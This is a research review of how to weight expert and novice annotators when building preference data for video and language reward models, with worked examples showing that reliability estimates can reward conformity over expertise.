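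| | Followed the stated property | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 |

Of the 47 videos that looked plausible, 34 ignored the physical property described in the prompt. In one of them, thick tea poured like water. Someone who saw only the video would accept it, but someone who had also read the prompt would reject it. Another video got the property right but looked implausible. A tape dispenser described as extremely heavy stayed put, but the robot's hand passed through it.

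One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34 plausible videos that ignored the property, often because its robot barely moved. Milkey and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish a video that contradicts the property from one with no action that could reveal it. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible videos still ignored the property. Members of the research team rated each video only once, so we can't tell how much raters would agree on either score.

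These results suggest that developers collecting preference pairs should tell annotators which conditions to assume and ask a separate question about visible plausibility. Otherwise, an apparent difference between experts and novices may come from experts reading the prompt more closely.

### Which violations call for an expert

Physical violations differ in why people miss them, and this affects how much expertise should help.

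| Violation | Example | Likely reason for missing it | What should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone notices it | A cup vanishes from a table | Looking elsewhere | More annotators |
| It needs attention | A hand passes through a cup for three frames | Too brief or too small | Slow motion, practice |
| Intuition misleads | A heavy ball lands well before a light one | A shared misconception | Training in physics, time to think |

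A physicist should have little advantage over a novice in spotting a cup that vanishes, because everyone knows that objects don't vanish. Pothiraj and colleagues cite research finding that even infants have some grasp of basic physical laws. For faults like this, it makes sense to use the cheapest annotators. Many faults in generated video seem to require only such common knowledge, or only attention, to spot. In exocentric videos, Physion-Eval's experts most often found objects whose texture or shape changed abruptly between frames, and materials that behaved wrongly. In egocentric videos, the most common faults were the same abrupt changes and objects that appeared, disappeared or turned into something else. Errors of force and motion, which would include a cup that falls wrongly, weren't among the two most common in either view.

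If a hand passes through a cup for three frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, the glitch lasts an eighth of a second. Everyone who sees it will recognise it as impossible, so training in mechanics should matter less than patience and the ability to replay the video in slow motion. Different people will probably miss different glitches, which makes their errors closer to independent.

Even so, a majority vote handles such errors badly, and developers can recover much of what novices miss in these cases by changing the aggregation rule. Suppose each viewer has a 40% chance of noticing a real glitch and a 10% chance of reporting one that isn't there, in line with the exocentric estimates above. A majority of five viewers finds only 32% of the glitches. If developers instead accept a glitch when at least two viewers report it, they find 66%, but false alarms rise from about 1% to 8%. Asking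 each viewer to say when the glitch happened would let someone check the reports, as the senior annotators did in Physion-Eval.

Neither slow motion nor a lower threshold corrects a misconception. Someone who believes that heavy balls fall much faster than light ones will see a film of this more clearly in slow motion and still find it normal. That person may also report a glitch in a physically correct film. Many novices hold the same belief, so they make the same errors, which can mislead any method that judges annotators by how often they agree. Expertise should matter most here, provided the experts have time to think.

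The experiments on falling objects support the claim that some intuitions mislead many people in the same direction, and Physion-Eval supports the claim that untrained viewers miss many visible glitches. The prediction that physics training helps mainly where intuition misleads is an inference, because none of these studies had trained and untrained people label the same generated videos. Nor did any measure how many faults in generated video involve a misconception. If few do, hiring physicists to label every clip would waste most of their time. It might be better to have them label scenes involving light and heat, although novices' trouble with those scenes could also come from faint visual cues.

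The seven novices who chose clip A, where the cup falls at constant speed, may not hold a misconception. They only had to follow one object along one line, and Kaiser and colleagues' results suggest that people judge such simple motion well when they watch it. The novices may have missed the constant speed only because the fall lasted half a second and they were looking at the light. Developers could replay both falls in slow motion and ask them which cup speeds up on the way down, and then which one falls like a real cup. Novices who see the difference and still choose clip A hold a misconception, but those who don't see it need a better view.

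## Does estimated reliability measure expertise or conformity?

Methods that estimate annotators' reliability from their labels can identify the experts when novices make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel out. But if most annotators share a misconception, they agree on the wrong answer, and the experts who disagree with them look unreliable.

### Seven novices, three experts and 100 clips

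Suppose seven novices and three experts mark the fall in each of 100 clips as plausible or faulty. Everyone is right on 60 clips. On the other 40, the novices all make the same mistake and the experts are right. The novices' true accuracy is 60% and the experts' is 100%.

Dawid and Skene's method, started from the majority labels, wrongly rates the novices as more reliable than the experts. The novices match the majority on all 100 clips and the experts match it on 60, so the method estimates their reliabilities at 1.00 and 0.60. More rounds don't help, because annotators with an estimated reliability of 1.00 have infinite weight and can't be outvoted.

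Starting from the correct answers instead gives the experts 1.00 and the novices 0.60, and the method stays there. But developers who don't know the answers need some way to choose between the two solutions. The usual criterion is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed labels. With one reliability per annotator, and leaving out a constant that is the same for both solutions, it is

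log-likelihood = Σ_j [c_j ln p_j + (100 − c_j) ln(1 − p_j)]

where c_j is the number of clips on which annotator j matches the solution's answers, and p_j = c_j/100. An annotator who matches all 100 answers adds nothing to the sum. One who matches 60 adds 60 ln 0.6 + 40 ln 0.4, or −67.3.

| Whose answers the solution accepts on the 40 clips | Novices' reliability | Experts' reliability | Log-likelihood |
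|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3 × −67.3 = −202 |
| Experts' (right) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 7 × −67.3 = −471 |

A value closer to zero means a better fit, so the wrong solution fits much better. Developers who follow Raykar and colleagues' advice to try several starting points, and who then keep the best fit, would discard the correct answers even if one run had found them.

The two log-likelihoods differ only because one solution treats three people as unreliable and the other treats seven. If the panel had seven experts and three novices, the same calculation would favour the experts. In this example, estimated reliability measures conformity to the larger group.

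The wrong solution still has the higher likelihood when the votes within each group aren't unanimous. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on every clip, while each novice is right 90% of the time on 60 clips but only 10% of the time on the 40 misleading ones. The expected log-likelihoods are then about −432 for the wrong solution and −574 for the right one. Giving each annotator a full confusion matrix doesn't help either. If the 40 misleading clips all show faulty falls and the other 60 are half plausible and half faulty, the original unanimous votes give log-likelihoods of −143 for the wrong solution and −335 for the right one.

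### The assumption that fails

The method goes wrong because the example violates Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, calls it the model's key assumption and writes it as a product:

P(l_1, …, l_M | y) = P(l_1 | y) × … × P(l_M | y)

where y is the true answer and l_m is annotator m's label. Under this assumption, seven novices with 60% accuracy would all give the same answer on only 3% of clips. In the example they do so on every clip, so the model needs another explanation for their agreement, and the simplest is that they are always right.

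The problem is that the novices' errors aren't independent, not that their accuracy is too low. *Snorkel* (2017) gives an upper limit on the error rate of a crowd's majority vote when its members err independently and are right more than half the time on average. For ten people with the panel's average accuracy of 72%, the limit is about 38%, but the panel's majority is wrong on 40% of the clips.

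More clips of the same kind wouldn't help, because the true answers can't be determined from the labels. A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different patterns of data. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reports that researchers have proved that a version with two possible labels, one accuracy per annotator and no missing votes is identifiable. The example has this kind of data, but the proof assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Without that assumption, a panel whose three experts share the misconception would produce the same 1,000 labels as a panel whose seven novices share it.

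Developers can still tell from the labels that something is wrong, without knowing any correct answers. If the experts really had a reliability of 0.60 and erred independently, any two of them would agree on 52% of clips (0.6² + 0.4²), but they agree on all of them. Annotators who look unreliable yet agree closely with each other probably have something in common, such as training or a misconception. Developers can then spend their money on finding out who is right about the disputed clips.

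### When there is no right answer

Judgements of taste may have no correct answer. Suppose the ten annotators had instead chosen the more beautiful clip in each of 100 pairs, and their votes had split in the same way. The method would again rate the experts at 0.60, but this would mean only that they applied the majority's standard to 60 pairs and a minority standard to the other 40.

Weighting annotators by estimated reliability can even give experts negative weights. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, trained writers chose the prompted AI excerpt as the better written 27% of the time. Suppose a panel consists mainly of general readers, whose majority prefers the AI excerpt in 70% of pairs, and each writer has the same 27% chance of choosing the AI excerpt in every pair. A writer would then match the majority only 41% of the time (0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.73). Because this is less than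 half, a weighted vote would count the writer's choices as evidence for the excerpts they rejected.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that an annotator's decisions on subjective tasks are often correlated across items. A model that assumes a single right answer can only treat an annotator who consistently applies a minority standard as someone who makes many errors. The remedies below can therefore improve estimates of who is right about physics, but for taste they mostly depend on a prior decision about whose standard counts.

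### Gold items

The obvious remedy for physics is to determine the correct answers for some clips. How well this works depends on which clips developers choose and how they use the answers.

Suppose they know the answers to k of the 40 misleading clips and hold those answers fixed while the model estimates everything else. The table compares the correct solution with one in which the novices' answers are still taken as correct on the remaining misleading clips. The correct solution's log-likelihood stays at −471.

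| Known misleading clips (k) | Novices' reliability | Experts' reliability | Log-likelihood of the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −202 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −333 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −411 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −465 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −473 |

The right solution fits better than the wrong one only once developers know the answers to 16 of the 40 misleading clips. If they choose gold items at random from all 100 clips, they need about 40 to include 16 misleading ones. When Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority labels, it stays at the wrong solution until developers know the answers to 24 misleading clips.

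Developers need far fewer gold items if they set the weights from those items alone. On ten random gold items, each expert gets ten right and each novice gets six on average. Adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one, as before, gives each expert a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40, and each novice ln(7/5), or 0.34. The three experts then outweigh the seven novices by 7.2 to 2.4 and decide every disputed clip correctly. The experts outweigh the novices whenever at least three of the ten gold items are misleading, which happens in about 85% of random draws. The joint method needs more gold items because it also counts the novices' agreement on the unchecked clips as evidence that they are right.

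If only 5 of the 100 clips were misleading, 58% of random ten-item tests would contain none of them. Everyone would get full marks on those tests, and the novices would outvote the experts because there are more of them. The clear-cut control items that Fleisig and colleagues mention as a quality check have the same weakness. They catch careless annotators, but careful novices with a misconception will pass.

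Developers therefore need to include misleading cases on purpose, but a test of only misleading cases causes a different error. If novices get all five cases wrong and experts get all five right, each novice has a weight of −1.79 and each expert has a weight of 1.79. On the 60 clips where everyone is right, the seven negative weights outweigh the three positive ones, so the method picks the answer that nobody gave. Developers can avoid this by mixing easy and misleading items, or by estimating reliability separately for each kind of clip.

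Research on intuitive physics suggests where to look for misleading cases involving falling objects, but the test won't cover a misconception that nobody has thought of.

### Declared credentials

Developers can instead use the priors in Raykar and colleagues' method to specify in advance which annotators are experts. In the 100-clip example, the right solution fits better than the wrong one only if the prior credits each expert with almost 670 imaginary correct answers, nearly seven times the number of real clips.

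A modest prior can still help as a starting point. If developers start by assuming that experts are 90% accurate and novices 60%, the three experts outweigh the seven novices, and the method finds the right answers and keeps them. But the log-likelihood still favours the wrong solution, so developers have to rely on credentials instead to decide who is right.

Credentials also vary in how well they indicate expertise. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. The experts gave a range for each unknown quantity, and about three-quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of whether the true values fell inside their ranges as often as they should have. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke), an earlier review of 33 of these studies,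 found that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate.

These results show that many experts misjudge their own uncertainty, which is different from getting yes-or-no questions wrong. A physicist could give ranges that are too narrow and still correctly judge that a cup isn't accelerating. The studies had no novice panels, so they don't show whether people without credentials would have done worse.

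### Cooke's performance weights

Cooke's own remedy, the Classical Model, tests experts before weighting them. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the true value should fall between those two percentiles 90% of the time. The method weights each expert's probability distributions by the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges.

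Cooke and colleagues repeatedly set the weights from about 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. The performance-weighted ranges were narrower but slightly less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

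They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. In each study, they shuffled the answers to every question among the panel members 1,000 times, creating artificial experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts had also differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore persistently better than others at judging uncertainty, and a test can identify them.

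The benefit for single best estimates is less clear. Averaging experts' medians, the usual practice, gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method. The performance-weighted method therefore cut the error by 39%, not by 65% as Cooke and colleagues state. Combining whole distributions with equal weights already cut it by 32%, so most of the reduction came from combining distributions rather than from weighting experts by performance.

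These studies also had few calibration questions, about 12 each, and some weights depended heavily on which ones the researchers used. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, the researchers calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them, it ranged from zero to 100% of the total.

For the cup clips, Cooke's method would work if the calibration questions included misleading falls. Developers could ask for probabilities instead of ranges, which would also separate novices who are unsure from those who are confidently wrong. Like gold items, the method doesn't work for judgments of beauty.

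### Schools of thought

Some methods allow more than one reasonable answer. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, group annotators who give similar answers to a task, and call the groups schools of thought. They estimate how large annotator i's group is on task k and then fit

group size = λ_i × μ_k + noise

where λ_i is the annotator's reliability and μ_k is the clarity of the task. An annotator who is usually in a large group gets a high λ_i. The method needs no single correct answer, and it can distinguish a sizeable minority view from random clicking, because people who click at random rarely form groups.

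But a larger group still makes its members look more reliable. In the 100-clip example, a novice is in a group of ten on 60 clips and a group of seven on 40, so the novice's average group size is 8.8. An expert's is 7.2. Even if the method identified every group perfectly, it would rate the experts about 12% lower than the novices. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a task is hard enough to mislead most workers into the same wrong answer. They consider it reasonable to trust the majority because crowdsourcing relies on the crowd anyway.

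The researchers tested the method on 402 Mechanical Turk workers. In a task that involved counting objects in four pictures, the five workers it rated most reliable answered 65, 5, 8 and 26. All but the last were correct, and the correct count there was 27. In the picture with 65 small human-shaped drawings, some workers answered zero, presumably because they didn't think drawings counted as humans. The method selected 65 because more people had given that answer, which in this case was also the one the researchers wanted.

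In two other tasks, workers chose the six most beautiful images out of twelve. Almost everyone made a different choice, and the researchers saw hardly any groups. This may be partly because there are 924 ways to choose six images from twelve. Tian and Zhu didn't compare workers by art training, so the result doesn't show whether experts would have formed a group of their own.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other and trains on each group's labels. It reports that this gives better predictions on subjective language tasks than using majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. In the 100-clip example, this kind of grouping would separate the seven novices from the three experts. Developers would then know that there are two groups, though someone would still have to decide which one to believe about physics.

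### The surprisingly popular answer

Annotators can also supply information that their votes don't contain. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to predict how others will answer. Their rule has four steps:

1. Each person answers the question.
2. Each person estimates what percentage of the others will give each answer.
3. The researchers average these estimates.
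4. They choose the answer that is more popular than the average estimate predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes because they knew Philadelphia was a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew why others would get it wrong. "Yes" therefore received fewer votes than the group had predicted, so the rule chose "no".

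The same could happen with the cup in clip A. Suppose seven novices say it falls correctly and predict that 95% of people will agree with them. Three experts say it doesn't, but they know the error is easy to miss and predict that 70% will say it falls correctly. On average, the ten annotators predict that 87.5% will say it falls correctly (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70), but only 70% do. "It falls incorrectly" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, even though the experts are outnumbered.

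Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. People know both percentages but not which case they are in, so their average prediction falls between the two. If the true answer is no, only 60% will say yes, which is fewer than predicted. They prove that the rule works for any yes-or-no question if there are enough people and everyone reasons perfectly from the same model of how answers arise. They also prove that votes and confidence ratings alone can't always reveal the correct answer, however many people take part.

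Real annotators may not know that much about each other. If the three experts think the error is obvious and predict that only 10% will say the cup falls correctly, the average prediction drops to 69.5%. The actual 70% is now slightly higher than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong answer. It would be better to recruit experts who know what novices get wrong, such as physics teachers.

In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals, where the most populous city is often a tempting wrong answer, but only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, which left the rule little chance to overturn the majority. Annotators hired online might make similar predictions.

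In one of the tests, 20 art professionals, mainly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no art training estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. They also predicted what share of each group would price a work above $30,000. The estimates of 14 professionals but only 5 students tracked the real prices to a statistically significant degree.

Even the professionals did badly as a group. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Most people know that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect required only about 25% of the votes for a high price, instead of 50%. This removed the bias toward low prices in both groups, and the rule distinguished cheap from expensive works about as well as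 the best individual in each group.

The art study therefore supports the claim that a shared belief can mislead even a majority of experts. It doesn't test whether the rule can find the experts in a mixed panel, because the researchers applied it to each group separately. It also provides little evidence about taste, since the price of a painting is a fact about the market. Participants said whether they liked each work and predicted how many people in each group would like it, but Prelec and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis.

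They suggest that the rule could help panels judge artistic merit. But when the question is which clip is more beautiful, the rule may favour the minority. If seven people prefer clip A and overestimate how many others do, clip B can be surprisingly popular without being better.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Developers can also state openly whose judgement they want instead of estimating reliability. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) do this for offensive text in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They argue that members of the group a statement targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, partly because it affects them.

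Their system has two parts. One predicts which group a text targets, and the other predicts how a particular annotator would rate the text, given the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey. Together, they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate it. The system's average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. In a check of 100 texts, its predicted groups were exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

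A reward model could use the same design. It would detect that a clip's main difficulty is a falling object and predict how people trained in mechanics would rate the clip, even if most of the annotators were novices. This would avoid the error in the 100-clip example, because the experts' influence wouldn't depend on how often others agreed with them. Annotators would have to declare their training, and the model would need enough experts to learn from.

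The results show that such a system can predict a group's ratings better, but not that the group is right. Fleisig and colleagues justify the choice of group for offensive text partly on moral grounds. Developers would need gold items to justify the choice for physics, and would need to know who will use the generated videos to justify it for taste.

### A missing test with real annotators

None of these studies compares estimated reliability with measured accuracy on a panel of real experts and novices judging generated video. Raykar and colleagues' test with one expert and seven novices used simulated radiologists who erred independently. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) simulates "systematic" errors for a related method, but these errors are specific to each annotator, so they don't represent a misconception that most of a panel shares.

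To test this directly, researchers could film real falls, alter the speed in some of the films, and have physicists and novices label them all. They could then estimate everyone's reliability without using the correct answers and compare it with their actual accuracy, separately for obvious errors and for ones that intuition gets wrong. If the estimates ranked the physicists below the novices on the second kind, they would be measuring conformity. Varying the share of physicists on the panel would also help, since the 100-clip example predicts that the ranking will reverse once they are in the majority.

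## Does modelling annotators improve reward models, and what does it cost?

Developers can also ask a more practical question than whether estimated reliability tracks expertise: does training with annotator weights produce a better model, and is the improvement worth the extra data? Most recent tests use language models and skip the separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula and defines an output's score as

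r(x) = β ln(π(x) / π_ref(x))

where π(x) is the probability that the generator produces output x, π_ref(x) is that probability before training, and β is a scaling constant. Bad votes mislead DPO in much the same way as they mislead a reward model, but the results are still only indirect evidence about reward models.

### MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers

Most tests with real annotators use MultiPref, where annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts (defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain) and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. There were 227 annotators, so each labelled about 184 pairs on average.

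Zhang and colleagues' analysis of diverging preferences found that annotators didn't agree much. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers directly. Under its main rule for combining labels, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of items, but both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six language models. PhyGround's ranking of video generators was similarly stable despite disagreements about individual items.

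Expertise may explain only some of the reversals. If all four annotators independently chose the better answer 70% of the time, two pairs that each agreed internally would still contradict each other 26% of the time. Researchers could check this by splitting each item's annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the groups have different standards, the mixed pairs should contradict each other less often than the expert and crowdworker pairs do.

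### Estimating reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the idea behind Crowd-BT to language models, with η_k again the probability that annotator k reports the true preference. Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability w that each vote is correct:

w = pη_k / (pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k))

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The second step trains the model with w as a soft label and sets η_k to the average w of that annotator's votes. Suppose the model thinks there is only a 20% chance that the annotator's choice is the better answer. If the annotator has a reliability of 0.9, training moves the model towards 69%. If the reliability is 0.6, it moves the model only towards 27%.

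The method works with one vote per pair because the model takes the place of a second annotator, so η_k measures how well an annotator agrees with the model. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could lead the method to give more weight to the wrong labels. If the model hasn't learned to detect that a cup falls at constant speed, an engineer's votes will look like errors, just as the experts' votes did in the 100-clip example.

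AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with reference answers. Training on MultiPref with a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators raised the win rate on this benchmark, adjusted for answer length, from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. With a different AI judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points.

It isn't clear that modelling annotators caused these gains. The method's largest length-adjusted gain, 7.0 points, came from data without annotator identifiers, where Cao and colleagues attributed every label to one virtual annotator. That gain also depended on the starting reliability. A value of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, but 0.75 and 0.99 both gave about 31%, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO. On MultiPref, they compared their method only with ordinary DPO, and not with a version that gives every annotator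 the same reliability, which would show how much the identifiers add.

The AI judge is another reason for caution. The method gives less weight to votes that differ from one language model's predictions, and another language model then scores the result. The method could therefore raise the score by moving the training data towards what language models already rate highly, whether or not experts would agree.

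The method seems to catch careless votes. In one pair from the data without identifiers, both answers correctly classified a text as being about a film. The vote went to the one that continued into a long series of unrelated problems, and the method gave this vote a 3.7% chance of being correct. Any careful reader could spot that mistake, so the example doesn't show that the method can recognise specialists. On MultiPref, most annotators had estimated reliabilities near 1, with a tail of much lower values. Cao and colleagues call the annotators in the tail noisy but don't report how many were experts, which would be easy to check because MultiPref records who the experts are.

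Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use all the votes on each pair. They run Dawid and Skene's method with three possible labels (A, B or tie) and drop the pairs that it considers ties. They then weight each remaining pair by how strongly its annotators agree, counting reliable annotators more:

weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with s = 1 − H

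H is the entropy of the weighted votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows, and λ controls how fast. At λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.50, so the most contested pairs still have more than half the weight of unanimous ones.

On MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.9 to 7.0 points across two language models and three training methods. For Llama-3-8B with DPO, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, or to 37.5% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene step. But that step also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, which removed many contested pairs from training. Removing the pairs on which annotators felt least confident gave only 36.1%. A closer comparison would remove pairs with split votes, without estimating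 annotator reliability.

Huang and colleagues also tested HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identifiers, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. The same model gained 3.0 points there, slightly more than on MultiPref. They argue that the positions reflect real differences in how people annotated, but the gain could equally mean that the method benefits little from knowing who the annotators are. On MultiPref, very low reliability estimates mostly belonged to people with few labels, so they reflected a lack of data rather than a lack of skill.

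### When the model already knows the answers

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM against reference answers instead of an AI judge. REALM trains a language model to classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions while learning one expertise value, β_k, for each annotator:

P(annotator k gives label y) = β_k P(y) + (1 − β_k)/K

where P(y) is the model's probability for label y and K is the number of possible labels. An annotator with β_k = 0 guesses at random.

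On real crowd labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews, REALM was on average 2.9 points more accurate than the best alternative. The largest gain, from 84.7% to 92.4%, came when each comment had only one label. But the researchers used only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference answers. For personal attacks, they chose 150 of each from a pool of 4,048. Ordinary panels of annotators probably vary less in skill. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM ranged from 0.2 points worse to 0.4 points better than the best alternative.

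REALM has difficulty estimating β_k when there are only two options, as in a preference pair. The formula predicts that an annotator will choose an answer 82% of the time if β_k = 0.8 and the model gives that answer 90% probability, but also if β_k = 1 and the model gives it 82%. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, REALM gave a simulated annotator with 90% accuracy a β_k of only 0.28, which implies 64% accuracy. It still ranked the annotators correctly.

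The PIQA simulation also tests the effect of a shared misconception. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Since each question had only one wrong answer, those two mostly made the same mistakes. Each question received one label, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model learned these errors under ordinary training and scored 26%, but it scored 76% with REALM.

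REALM probably succeeded because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly, so its answers matched the accurate annotator's from the start. The labels alone can't explain the success, because trusting the two inaccurate annotators would fit more of them. REALM also had to update its expertise values quickly enough. With a medium-sized model, accuracy was 66% at an update rate of 0.5 but 42% at 0.1, and developers would need some known answers to choose between the two rates. A video reward model could give more weight to an outnumbered engineer's labels in the same way only if it had already learned something about how things fall.

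### Inferring whether users pay attention

Chatbot users sometimes choose between two answers to their own question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users often know the subject better than hired annotators, but have little reason to choose carefully. Gold items and repeated questions don't suit this setting because the platform doesn't control what people ask. Cai and Li propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and assume that

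P(user j chooses the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η_j(μ − ½)

where η_j is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The choices alone don't reveal μ. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly guessing (η_j = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of pairs that engineers or language experts label.

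The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model making the attentive choices. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

The main tests also assume that all attentive users have the same μ, which is false if experts have different standards. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers judged the prompted AI excerpt better written 57% of the time, while trained writers did so 27% of the time. If a platform treated the AI system as the stronger model and set μ to 0.57, it would rate the trained writers' attentiveness near zero and discard their votes.

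The table summarises how researchers tested these methods. Gains are in percentage points.

| Study | Annotators | Measure of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, main test | One virtual annotator | AI judge | Up to 7.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | 227 real people | AI judge | 3.0 and 4.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MultiPref | 227 real people | AI judge | 0.9 to 7.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Real labels, stand-in identities | AI judge | 0.1 to 11.7 |
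| Ghiasvand and colleagues, crowd labels | Real workers of mixed skill | Reference answers | 2.9 on average |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues, simulation | Simulated | Correct answers | 5.0 on average |
| Cai and Li | Simulated | Win rate over the starting model | 1 to 6 |

None of these results measures whether modelling annotators makes a reward model agree more with experts. Researchers could test this with MultiPref by training one reward model with annotator weights and one without, then comparing how often each predicts the experts' choices on new pairs.

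### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use what they know about annotators before collecting a vote. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) describe the problem that how far to trust a judgement depends on who made it and how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task. Existing training methods assumed that all judgements came from the same distribution, so they couldn't use these differences. Daniels-Koch and Freedman added the problem to an existing benchmark for learning from human feedback and explored ways of choosing both the question and the person who answers it.

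*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) compares an algorithm that chooses which teacher to query with one that queries teachers at random. On a conference recommendation task, the algorithm that chose its teachers consistently earned more reward. The random one tried all the options about equally often and typically failed to identify the best.

Choosing which annotator answers each question could help most when annotators have different strengths. In the earlier example of the cinematographer and the engineer, sending each question to whoever knows its subject better gives the same 90% accuracy as weighting their votes by subject, but needs one vote per question instead of two. But developers need to know what each question is about and who is good at it. They can often tell this from the question's wording and the annotators' training. Otherwise, they must use some questions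 to find out.

### Weighting people by their own consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators rate the same item consistently, and exclude or down-weight judgements that change a lot. One annotator in their data scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a collection of harm ratings, annotators scored prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

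Self-consistency doesn't depend on what other people think, so an expert who disagrees with everyone else can still get a high weight. But a novice who believes that things fall at a steady speed can be just as consistent. If all ten annotators in the 100-clip example repeated their answers perfectly, they would all have the same weight, and the seven novices would still outvote the other three. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect someone who consistently applies a different criterion, such as taking "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of responses a score of 2 on boundaries would probably also pass a consistency check.

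A poorly designed consistency check can also penalise careful judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues' first count of inconsistencies in the harm ratings included every gap of at least 15 points between similar prompts, but in four of the seven pairs, one prompt deserved a higher harm rating. The same rule would count an engineer as inconsistent for rating two similar-looking falls differently because one is wrong. Repeating the same clip avoids this problem, though annotators may remember their first answer.

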